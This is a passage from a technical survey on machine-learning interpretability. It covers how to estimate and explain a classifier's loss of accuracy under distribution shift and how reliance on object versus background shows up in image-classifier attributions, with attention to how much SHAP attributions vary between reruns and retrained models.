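One can also weight the familiar examples so that they resemble the new data, rather than pairing inputs. If light objects make up 20% of the familiar data and 60% of the new data, each familiar light object counts three times and each familiar heavy object counts half. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) does this for all features at once.

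Like XPE, their method requires labeled familiar data and unlabeled new data. It sorts each feature, and the classifier's score, into ten bins. Let $\Phi(x)$ record which bins an input falls into. The method looks for the weights $q_i$ that are closest to equal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that give the familiar data the same share in every bin as the $m$ new inputs:

$$\min_q \sum_i q_i \ln(n q_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\,\Phi(x_i) = \frac1m\sum_j \Phi(x_j^{\text{new}}).$$

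Here $n$ is the number of familiar examples, and the weights sum to 1. The solution has the form $q_i \propto e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i)}$, so a computer only has to find the vector $\xi$, with one number per bin. The estimated error on the new data is the weighted error on the familiar data, $\sum_i q_i\,L(f(x_i), y_i)$.

To explain a shift, the method repeats the weighting with different subsets of features. It selects the smallest subset that makes the familiar data resemble the new data almost as well as the best subset does. This assumes that the shift began in a few features and that the other features still depend on those few and the label as before. The method lists the features that shifted but does not estimate how much each contributed to the loss of accuracy.

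Amoukou and colleagues created 292 shifts by splitting three datasets (on income, credit and health) according to the value of one feature. Among the shifts that did not reduce accuracy (the error stayed the same or fell slightly), the method correctly identified the shifted feature 71% of the time, compared with 60% and 29% for two versions of an earlier method.

The method often estimated the error well. In the same 292 shifts, it detected 76.5% of those that raised the error and gave a false alarm for 5.6% of the others. On census data from different states and years, where the error rose by 0.24 to 0.34, its estimates were off by 0.055 on average, compared with at least 0.163 for the alternatives. It detected 97.8% of these natural shifts, and false alarms were impossible because all of them raised the error.

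The estimate is reliable only if some single classifier does well on both datasets and the bins capture the ways classifiers could disagree. The example of the can and the plastic jug meets the first condition, because heat alone separates metal from plastic in both datasets, but it fails the second. The touch classifier labels every familiar object correctly, so the weighted error is zero whatever the weights are and cannot reveal a mistake on a combination of heat and weight that never occurred in the familiar data.

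### SGShift

With even a modest number of labels from the new domain, an engineer can look for the mistakes directly. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present SGShift, which keeps the original model fixed and learns the smallest correction that makes it fit the new labels. In its simplest form, the correction adds a multiple $\delta_j$ of each standardized feature to the score:

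$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i) + \delta\cdot x_i,\ y_i\big) + \lambda\sum_j |\delta_j|.$$

The sum runs over the $n$ labeled new examples. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, makes most of the corrections exactly zero. A nonzero correction suggests that the feature's relation to the label has changed. A stricter version adds a synthetic "knockoff" of every feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. This version keeps a feature only if its correction is clearly larger than its knockoff's.

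SGShift assumes that correcting a few features is enough, and it can't always distinguish a changed relation from a flaw in the original model. Suppose the engineer labels some of the light metal and heavy plastic objects. Subtracting 4·weight from the score would fix all the answers, so SGShift might list weight as a feature whose relation to material changed. But nothing about metal has changed, and the errors come from a spurious cue the classifier learned. A further version of the method absorbs flaws that appear in both domains, but it would not absorb this one, which causes no errors on the familiar objects. Knowing to correct the weight term is still useful for repairing the classifier.

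Correlated features also make a loss of accuracy hard to trace. If every new metal object is at (1, −1) and every new plastic one at (−1, 1), adding 4·heat gives the same scores as subtracting 4·weight. Only objects with other combinations of heat and weight could distinguish the two corrections.

To test whether SGShift finds the right features, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder replaced the real labels in three hospital datasets with labels from a fitted model, and changed how that model used randomly chosen features in the new domain. The table shows the AUC for ranking changed features above unchanged ones when a few features changed and the original classifier was a different type of model from the one that produced the labels.

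| Method | Diabetes readmission | COVID-19 hospitalization | Hospital costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in SHAP values between two models | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SGShift, basic | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SGShift with knockoffs | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The SHAP method trains a separate model on each domain, so it also uses labels from the new domain. On the diabetes data, it was almost as good as basic SGShift, and adding knockoffs to SGShift helped more than switching from SHAP to basic SGShift. On the hospital cost data, the knockoff version found more than half of the changed features with 100 labeled examples from the new domain and over 85% with 500, at a false positive rate of 5%. Under a stricter procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries, the knockoff version found only 21% of the changed features in the diabetes data.

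On real data, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder compared COVID-19 patients from before 2022 with those from January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. The largest correction was negative and applied to respiratory failure, which had become a weaker sign that a patient would be in hospital. This agrees with medical findings that Omicron infects lung cells less easily. They also found 87 pairs of US states in which an income model did worse in the second state. In every pair, correcting for fewer than half the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and in many pairs fewer than 5% were enough. They acknowledge that this shows a small correction is sufficient, but not that the underlying change was confined to those features.

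### Dividing the measured loss

SGShift ranks features by the correction they need, which can differ from the accuracy they cost. With labels from both domains, one can divide the measured loss more directly. Let $R(a, b)$ be the classifier's error when the inputs come from domain $a$ and the labels depend on the inputs as in domain $b$. Then

$$R(\text{new},\text{new}) - R(\text{old},\text{old}) = \big[R(\text{new},\text{old}) - R(\text{old},\text{old})\big] + \big[R(\text{new},\text{new}) - R(\text{new},\text{old})\big].$$

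The first bracket is the cost of covariate shift, and the second is the cost of concept shift. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a loss of performance further with Shapley values, treating each distribution that may have changed as a player. It also points out that many shifts have no effect on performance and some improve it. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to models that outline structures in medical images. Both papers start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

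*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not require a full graph. It measures how well a change in each feature alone would explain where accuracy rose and fell. In a simulation, one feature's coefficient in the rule that generates the labels fell from 2 to 0.8, and another's went from 0.4 to −0.4. The first changed more, but the second explained more of the lost accuracy, probably because the second feature now pushed the model's predictions in the wrong direction, while the first still pushed them in the right one.

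Even with labels, the middle quantity, $R(\text{new},\text{old})$, can't always be estimated. It depends on how the old relation would have labeled the new inputs, and we can learn this from the old data only if they contain similar inputs. If the familiar objects were all either heavy metal or light plastic, for example, the old data contain nothing similar to a light metal can.

Where the two domains overlap, the results can be much more specific than a list of changed inputs. Feng and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, and the drop was mainly due to covariate shift. Nearly all the variables had significantly different averages in the two groups. Yet two diagnoses, conditions caused by drugs or toxins and mental or substance use disorders in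 remission, had the highest estimated contributions to the shift in diagnoses, and most others contributed little or nothing. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

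## Object and background in image classifiers

The heart failure study could single out two diagnoses because each had its own column, which meant the same thing for every patient. Pixels have no such fixed meaning. If the robot also had a camera, the pixel in row 80 and column 120 might show a jug's handle in one photograph and the kitchen counter in the next. The engineer would learn almost nothing from that pixel's average attribution over many photographs. Before comparing images from two domains, the engineer has to group the pixels into regions that mean the same thing in every picture.

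### Grouping pixels into regions

The most common grouping has just two regions, the object and everything else. It requires a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. If $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $O$ is the set of pixels in the mask, the share of attribution inside the object is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{p \in O} A_p}{\sum_{p} A_p}.$$

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) uses this formula. It works for maps without negative values, such as those from Grad-CAM. With negative values, the object's share can exceed 100%. If the object contributed 6 and the background −2, for example, the share would be 150%. Counting only positive values avoids this but discards any evidence in the background against the class.

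Many datasets mark each object only with a rectangular box. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) lists several easily confused measures for this case. The "energy game" is the portion of the attribution that falls inside the box. The "positive percentage" compares positive with negative attributions inside the box and excludes the background.

Another approach keeps only the strongest pixels, for example those above half the map's maximum, and compares this set $H$ with the mask by intersection over union (IoU):

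$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap O|}{|H \cup O|}.$$

Attribution maps normally have a low intersection over union (IoU) with object masks, because a map may mark only part of an object. If the handle makes up a quarter of a jug, a map that marks only the handle has an IoU of 0.25, even though every marked pixel lies on the jug. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), all the attribution methods had average IoUs of about 0.20 to 0.30 with the masks of everyday objects.

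Masks of named parts, such as a beak or a wheel, allow a finer comparison. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2024), in *TIDE*, compute how much of part $k$ a map covers. With the map $S$ and the part's mask $G^k$ both scaled from 0 to 1, the overlap is

$$O^k = \frac{\sum_p \min(S_p, G^k_p)}{\sum_p G^k_p}.$$

A map that is bright everywhere would score 1 for every part, so this number should be paired with one that penalises brightness elsewhere. Maps computed from a network's internal features also have a deeper problem, which *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) examines. The features at one part of an object can carry information about other parts. The features at a bird's wing might encode the shape of its beak, for instance, and the map would then highlight the wing. One of the paper's tests checks how often the part that best predicts an attribute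 is the part where the attribute is found.

Finally, the engineer can segment the whole scene into objects, such as a jug, a counter and a window, and treat each as a single feature. With six objects, exact Shapley values need only 64 evaluations. The engineer can then measure how much counters contribute to "metal" in kitchens and in warehouses. This is useful because, as *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) notes, a model may learn to associate other objects in the scene with the labelled class, and standard accuracy measures would not reveal it. As before, the result depends on what replaces an object when it is removed.

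### The effect of object size

The inside share can change just because the object takes up less of the picture. Suppose a 100-pixel picture shows a metal jug on a kitchen counter. One classifier adds 3 to the score for "metal" for each jug pixel and 1 for each counter pixel. Another recognises the jug by its handle and the kitchen by its general look, so the jug always adds 60 and the counter always adds 30. The jug fills 40 pixels in a close photograph and 10 in a distant one.

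| Classifier | Photograph | Inside share | Outside–inside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up pixels | close | 67% | 0.33 |
| Adds up pixels | distant | 25% | 0.33 |
| Recognises the handle | close | 67% | 0.33 |
| Recognises the handle | distant | 67% | 0.06 |

The last column shows a ratio from *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), the average attribution per pixel outside the object divided by the average inside it. For the classifier that adds up pixels, this ratio correctly stays the same, while the inside share falls by more than half. For the other classifier, the inside share stays the same but the ratio changes, which could be misread as a new focus on the jug. Neither measure is reliable for every classifier, so an engineer should compare photographs whose objects are similar in size.

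Adhikari and Mopuri compared objects that filled 30% to 50% of the picture with objects that filled less than 20%. The average inside share was similar in both groups, so the networks they tested apparently behaved more like the second classifier. But the two groups contained different photographs, and Adhikari and Mopuri did not test what happens when the same object shrinks.

### Traffic signs in town and country

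Engineers often treat attribution on the background as a symptom of overfitting. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for driving perception in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They generated six sets of synthetic images of 82 German traffic signs, with 500 training and 600 test images per sign in each set. In three sets, the background matched the sign, so wildlife warnings stood in the countryside and warnings about children stood in towns, while the other three had random backgrounds. The sets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

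They trained three kinds of network on each set and computed the inside share for 16,400 test images with matching backgrounds. For SHAP, they divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 squares and counted only positive values. The table shows results for the networks trained only on front views of the signs.

| Network | SHAP, random backgrounds in training | SHAP, matching backgrounds | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds in training | Grad-CAM, matching backgrounds |
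|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

As expected, training with matching backgrounds usually moved some attribution to the background. However, this changed the SHAP shares by at most 0.03, while ResNet50 differed from the other networks by about 0.1. The attribution method mattered even more. Grad-CAM put 55% of the attribution inside the sign for one ConvNeXt network and 82% for a smaller one, although their SHAP shares hardly differed. An engineer could not infer anything about a network's training data from a single measurement, such as an inside share of 0.63.

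The task also affected the share. Sielemann and colleagues trained further networks on signs of one shape only. For ConvNeXt-Small, this raised the inside share by 0.07 for triangular signs, 0.04 for circular ones and 0.03 for rectangular ones, which is two to four times the effect of random backgrounds on the same signs. They suggest that a network has to use the surroundings to detect a sign's outline, and that the outline is useless when all signs have the same one. This is plausible, but the new networks also had to distinguish only 25 signs instead of 82, which might have raised the share too.

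Size may again explain some of the differences between shapes. Rectangular signs had the highest inside shares (0.72 to 0.74 for ConvNeXt-Small), followed by circular signs (0.65 to 0.67) and triangular signs (0.58 to 0.62). A triangle fills about half of the square around it and a circle fills 79%, so area alone would produce this order.

The extra attention to the background did very little harm. After training with matching backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Small was 99.89% accurate on matching backgrounds and 99.80% on random ones. After training with random backgrounds, it was 99.88% accurate on matching backgrounds and 99.83% on random ones. Across all networks and camera settings, training with matching backgrounds gave a small but statistically significant advantage on matching test images. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background attention is not harmful in itself and that its value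 depends on where the classifier will be used.

I think the experiment supports the first half of that conclusion only for weak cues. A background that distinguishes town from country cannot identify one sign out of 82, and the signs were so easy to recognize that the networks hardly needed the background. Sielemann and colleagues also computed attributions only on matching backgrounds, so they compared different classifiers on one domain rather than one classifier on a familiar and a new domain.

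### Photographs with swapped backgrounds

Backgrounds can be much more informative in ordinary photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, with altered versions in which the object or background is missing or comes from another picture. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The paper's measure of reliance on the background is the difference in accuracy between images with the object pasted onto a background from its own class and images with it pasted onto one from a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the flaws cancel out.

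Adhikari and Mopuri measured both accuracy and attributions on these pictures. They compared a ResNet50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one trained only on the nine classes.

| | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original photographs | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy, background from the same class | 89.6% | 90.7% |
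| Accuracy, background from a random class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| Share of attribution on the background | under 40% | over 60% |

The two networks were equally accurate on the original images, but with a wrong background, the second network's accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points and the first's by 5.8. The attributions correctly showed which network relied more on backgrounds. Adhikari and Mopuri credit the first network's smaller drop to its larger training set. Training to distinguish many similar animals and vehicles may also have helped, because the background is rarely enough to tell them apart.

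Within one network, the attributions were much less informative. Among pictures that the network classified correctly in every version, the background's share of the attribution stayed about the same whether the background was the original or came from another class. When Adhikari and Mopuri painted the background black, it still received over 30% of the attribution, and backgrounds of noise or a uniform average colour received similar shares. This may be partly because attribution methods mark pixels that a network cannot use. But a black background also makes the object's outline easy to see, so it still carries some information. In either case, the background should be expected to receive some attribution even from a classifier that ignores the scene, and an engineer should measure that share on blank backgrounds before judging any other figure.

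The background's share was about 20% higher in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones. The higher share may be a useful warning sign, but it could be a consequence of the mistake as much as a clue to its cause, because the maps explained whichever class the network ranked first. If a network calls a dog on a lake a boat, a map for "boat" should highlight the lake. In one example, however, a ResNet50 gave labels such as "lakeside" to a picture of a sofa by the water, but the Grad-CAM map for its top class highlighted the sofa.

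An earlier study had already found that maps and direct tests can disagree. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with masks for each object and for 18 attributes such as wings and wheels. They added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, and measured accuracy. If $a_{\text{fg}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

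$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies, given their average. For example, accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 give an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative value means that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object did.

All the networks were at least 90% accurate on clean pictures, but their sensitivities differed greatly. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool a network) had the lowest RFS. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger. The average IoU between Grad-CAM maps and object masks was similar for all the networks, so the maps did not show the differences found with noise. The maps were more useful for finding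 suspicious pictures. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked photographs by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, the lowest-ranked included ships with the water highlighted and birds with twigs highlighted.

The disagreement may arise because features at the object's pixels also carry information about the background. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) examined networks that outline and label objects, trained on images in which object and background were strongly correlated. A simple classifier could predict the type of background from a few components of the features at the object's pixels. Grad-CAM works on internal features of this kind, so a bright spot on a bird might be partly due to the water around it.

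### When the background should count

A classifier that ignored the background would do badly on some pictures. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a keyboard so blurred that it looks like a white blob. People recognise it at once when they see the office around it.

When blur weakens the evidence from the object, attribution should shift towards the background. Suppose the sharp image of the keyboard favours "keyboard" by odds of 99 to 1, and the office favours it by 4 to 1. If the two are independent within each class, an ideal classifier multiplies the odds, or equivalently adds their logarithms. The office then supplies 1.39 of the total log odds of 5.98, or 23%. If blur reduces the odds from the object to 1.5 to 1, the office supplies 1.39 of 1.79, or 77%. The same rule is correct for both pictures, provided that keyboards are still common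 in offices in the new domain.

Ying and colleagues tested whether networks can both use and ignore context. They made two datasets by pasting objects onto coloured backgrounds in one and scenes in the other, with backgrounds that usually matched the object's class in training, and trained 170 networks on each. They then tested the networks on sharp objects with unrelated backgrounds and on damaged objects, such as blurred or foggy ones, with the usual backgrounds. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for the coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for the scenes.

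They also directly weakened the background features inside networks trained on scenes, which raised accuracy on unrelated backgrounds by 0.35 percentage points and lowered it on damaged objects by 0.92. These results suggest that relying on the background hurts accuracy when the background is unrelated and helps when the object is damaged. The effects are small, but they are better evidence for this than the correlations.

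The tests make the conflict look sharper than it would usually be, because the background was useless for classification in the first test and perfectly predicted the class in the second. On the coloured backgrounds, ordinary training gave 29.1% accuracy on the first test and 95.2% on the second, while the best existing method for reducing reliance on backgrounds gave 41.1% and 92.7%. That method therefore gained 12 points on the first test and lost 2.5 on the second, which would be a worthwhile trade for most purposes.

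In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) compared 32 networks and found that more powerful ones used backgrounds more and also recognised objects better when the background was missing or replaced. Attribution on the background therefore can't show that a network would fail without it. An engineer can test this by replacing the background and checking whether the network still classifies the object correctly.

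### Photographs, sketches and paintings

Research on domain generalization, which aims to make classifiers work in domains absent from their training data, often uses changes of visual style. PACS, a standard benchmark, has seven classes of objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The loss of accuracy between styles is large and well measured. Agarwal and colleagues report that a network with ordinary training on photographs averaged 33.7% accuracy on the other three styles, and one trained on paintings averaged 65.4%.

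There is much less evidence about attributions. Agarwal and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps from an earlier method that miss a bird's beak and feathers, or a person's eyes and lips, when the background or style changes. Maps from their own network, which they trained with masks of such parts, still highlight those features in sketches, cartoons and paintings. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp, 2021) includes maps in which the proposed network highlights a sketched horse's back and muzzle, while an ordinary network highlights less of the animal. The maps in both papers are selected illustrations. Agarwal and colleagues computed the overlap between maps and parts on training images, to decide which parts mattered for each class, but did not report how it changed between styles.

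They did run a related test on sketches, using a system trained on photographs. The system compares the internal features at each highlighted part with an average from the training photographs, and flags a possible mistake if the two differ too much. It flagged nothing in 72.2% of sketches, and 93.8% of those answers were correct. Overall accuracy before any correction was 74.8%, so only about a quarter of the flagged answers were right. The features at highlighted parts were therefore a good guide to errors in a new style, at least for a network with this special training.

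Checking the highlighted regions can fail to reveal a misclassification when parts of one object resemble parts of another. In one sketch, the network mistook an elephant for a guitar because the lines on its trunk resembled strings and its eyes resembled tuning knobs. The highlighted regions were on the elephant, and their features matched those of a real guitar.

A proper comparison of styles would report the inside share or part overlap for all test pictures, with objects of similar size. It would also account for the empty backgrounds of many sketches, since a higher inside share on sketches might only mean that there was little outside the object for the classifier to use.

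### Shape and texture

Even when an attribution map lies entirely on the object, it doesn't show which of the object's features the classifier used. Bright pixels on a cat's side could reflect its fur or its outline, and only the outline is likely to remain in a sketch. Researchers have mainly tried to separate such features by changing the images. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that convolutional networks usually classified the resulting images by texture, while people usually classified them by shape.

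Such a conflict shows which cue a classifier follows, but not whether it needs that cue to classify correctly. The touch classifier, for example, followed weight when heat and weight disagreed on the unseen objects. Yet if the engineer replaces each seen object's weight with the average for the seen objects, the classifier still classifies all of them correctly from heat.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. They also pointed out that the texture in the 2019 pictures filled the background as well as the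 object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence across the image.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply have destroyed more information than smoothing did. To compare the two kinds of damage, they describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate $J$, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a change to the pictures is then

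$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the classes are half as well separated as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, both at many strengths. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping, so they seemed to rely more on texture than on shape. Vision transformers generally kept more accuracy after both changes.

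This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, partly because of the matching and partly because Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves the picture in one piece. Even without matching, ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping at one typical setting. A weakness of the damage scale is that its hand-designed features may respond differently to a loss of texture than to a loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result depends on these features and on the two ways of changing the pictures.

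For an engineer who expects sketches, tests that suppress texture are still more relevant than tests that put an elephant's skin on a cat's outline. A sketch of a cat has little texture of any kind, so the classifier has to recognize the cat without its fur, but there is no conflicting texture to mislead it.

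## How much attributions vary without any change of domain

In the traffic sign experiment, training with matching backgrounds changed the share of SHAP attribution inside the sign by at most 0.03. A change that small is hard to interpret without knowing how much the share varies between networks trained on the same images, or between runs of the attribution program on one network. Likewise, a shift in attributions between familiar and new data is evidence of something new only if it is larger than the variation within one domain.

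*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) made such a comparison for field trials of maize. It used a list of 16 numbers, based partly on SHAP values, to describe how the influence of genetic differences on yield depended on weather and soil. It compared lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Lists from resampled data within one context had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.95. Comparing each year from 2020 to 2023 with the years before it gave only 0.01 to 0.36, so resampling noise can't explain most of the change.

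### Rerunning the attribution program

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model by evaluating a sample of feature subsets and filling in absent features from a sample of reference data. Both samples are usually random, so two runs can give different attributions for the same prediction.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* explained every test case five times with the same model, drawing 100 new reference rows each time. The table shows the results for one type of neural network on three datasets. The leading feature is the one with the largest absolute attribution, averaged over the five runs.

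| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Runs that ranked the leading feature first | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 96–97% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 96–97% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 70.2% | 42.9% |

Explanations could change between runs even when the prediction was confident. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run listed the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another listed savings, checking account status and credit history. This applicant was an extreme case, but for the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

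On Give Me Some Credit, two measures of stability gave conflicting results. The straight-line distance between two runs' lists of attributions almost never exceeded a random baseline, but the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs. The baselines partly explain the conflict. The distance baseline is based on dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, which gives a threshold of about 0.12 by the paper's formula. Attributions from 100 random rows were on average within about 0.01 of those computed with all the training data, so the distance between runs was very unlikely to exceed that threshold. Tiny changes can, however, reorder attributions that are small and close together, and replacing just one of the top three features was enough to exceed the baseline for that measure.

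The results also help separate the two sources of randomness. KernelSHAP evaluated all 1,024 subsets of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, so the differences there came from the reference rows. Increasing the number of reference rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced changes in the top three from 49% of pairs to 19%. For German Credit, KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. Even with all 790 training rows as the reference, the top three changed in about 9–13% of pairs for neural networks.

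In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) propose a way to decide how far down a feature ranking to trust. They run the explainer 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and find the largest set of top-ranked features in which no two distributions overlap too much. With a random forest, SHAP's attributions were practically identical across runs on two of their four datasets, while LIME's varied more.

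### Sampling the reference data

For a linear classifier, one can calculate how much an attribution varies with the choice of reference sample. The touch classifier's attribution for weight is 3 times the difference between the object's weight and the reference mean. The mean weight of $K$ randomly chosen training objects has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the attribution has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.3 with 100 objects and 0.075 with 1,600.

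An example in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how sampling noise affects attributions. The model adds four features, whose values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 random rows of values between 0 and 10 as the reference, the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. If each feature's reference mean had been exactly 5, the attributions would have been −4, −3, −2 and −1.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as large a reference sample as possible, perhaps the whole training set. An engineer comparing two groups of objects should also use the same sample for both. With the touch classifier, any error in the reference mean then shifts both groups' attributions equally, so the difference between their averages doesn't change. If each group had a separate sample of 100, the references alone would give the difference in average attribution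 for weight a standard error of 0.42.

### Retraining the classifier

Training is often random too. Neural networks usually start from random weights, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) explains that boosted trees vary when each tree is fitted to a random sample of rows and columns. To isolate this variation, the paper's experiments use the same attribution method and reference data for every retrained model, and explain predictions for the same 200 patients.

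In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained boosted trees 50 times on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They called a pair of features unstable if its order reversed more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 37% were unstable when each model had its own test patients, compared with 23% when all models had the same training and test patients. Part of the apparent variation between models therefore came from changes in the data.

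They also found that retraining caused more instability than rerunning the explanation program. Across 20 neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, compared with 11% when they explained a single network 20 times with different samples of 50 reference rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports a similar pattern on its two small datasets, but on the two with at least 36,000 training rows, rerunning the program generally caused more disagreement than retraining. Since either can be the larger source of disagreement, an engineer has to measure both.

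The type of model can also affect attributions. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict the thickness of polymer fibres from four settings. Every model ranked solution concentration first. The average rank correlation between models was 0.584, which they call moderate agreement. But models that agreed on the first feature and ordered the other three at random would average 0.6, so the models showed no overall agreement on the order of the other three.

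### Features that carry the same information

Suppose the robot measures weight with one sensor in its wrist and another in its elbow, and the readings nearly always agree. One training run might produce the score 2·heat + 2·wrist + 1·elbow, and the next 2·heat + 1·wrist + 2·elbow. The two classifiers give familiar objects nearly the same scores but rank the sensors in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts the feature with the larger attribution first, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if retraining can produce models that order some pair of features in opposite ways. A complete ranking of the wrist and elbow sensors, for example, must put one first, say the wrist. If the ranking is also stable, it puts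 the wrist first for every model, so it is not faithful to the models in which the elbow has the larger attribution.

Most of this conclusion is already in the premise that such models exist, so the more useful question is how often the order reverses. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' attributions over retrained models, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normal, one model reverses the average order with probability

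$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when the features are equally important on average and about 2% when $\Delta = 2\sigma$.

In simulated data with correlations of 0.9 within groups of features, two features from the same group differed in their order of importance between 48% of pairs of models. In the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, also reversed order 48% of the time. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but reversed only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair of features in 68% of them. This does not mean that most rankings are unreliable, since a single pair was enough for a dataset to count.

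They propose averaging attributions over many retrained models and accepting ties. With 25 models, this reduced reversals in the simulated data to below 1%, but perimeter and area still reversed 30% of the time. They report no reversals with 50 models, probably because they had trained only 50, so every average included the same ones. By their own formula, this pair needs about 120 models. Adding up the attributions of features that duplicate each other often solves the problem with less computation. The wrist and elbow together have a coefficient of 3 in both classifiers. The separate coefficients still matter if the two readings might stop matching in a new domain, since a broken elbow sensor would do more damage to the second classifier.

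### Encoding a feature differently

Rounding a feature can change attributions in ways that look like a change of domain. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict income from census data, then, without changing the forest, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel tried three, five and ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions each time.

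The median change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age was 2.4 to 59 times the median change from rerunning the program on exact ages. The largest ratio is so high mainly because the noise was so small. In that case, the attribution changed by 0.0215, about two percentage points of predicted probability, compared with 0.00036 for a rerun. The rankings hardly changed. Their median rank correlation with the original rankings was at least 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. In Give Me Some Credit, by contrast, small changes in the attributions often changed the top three.

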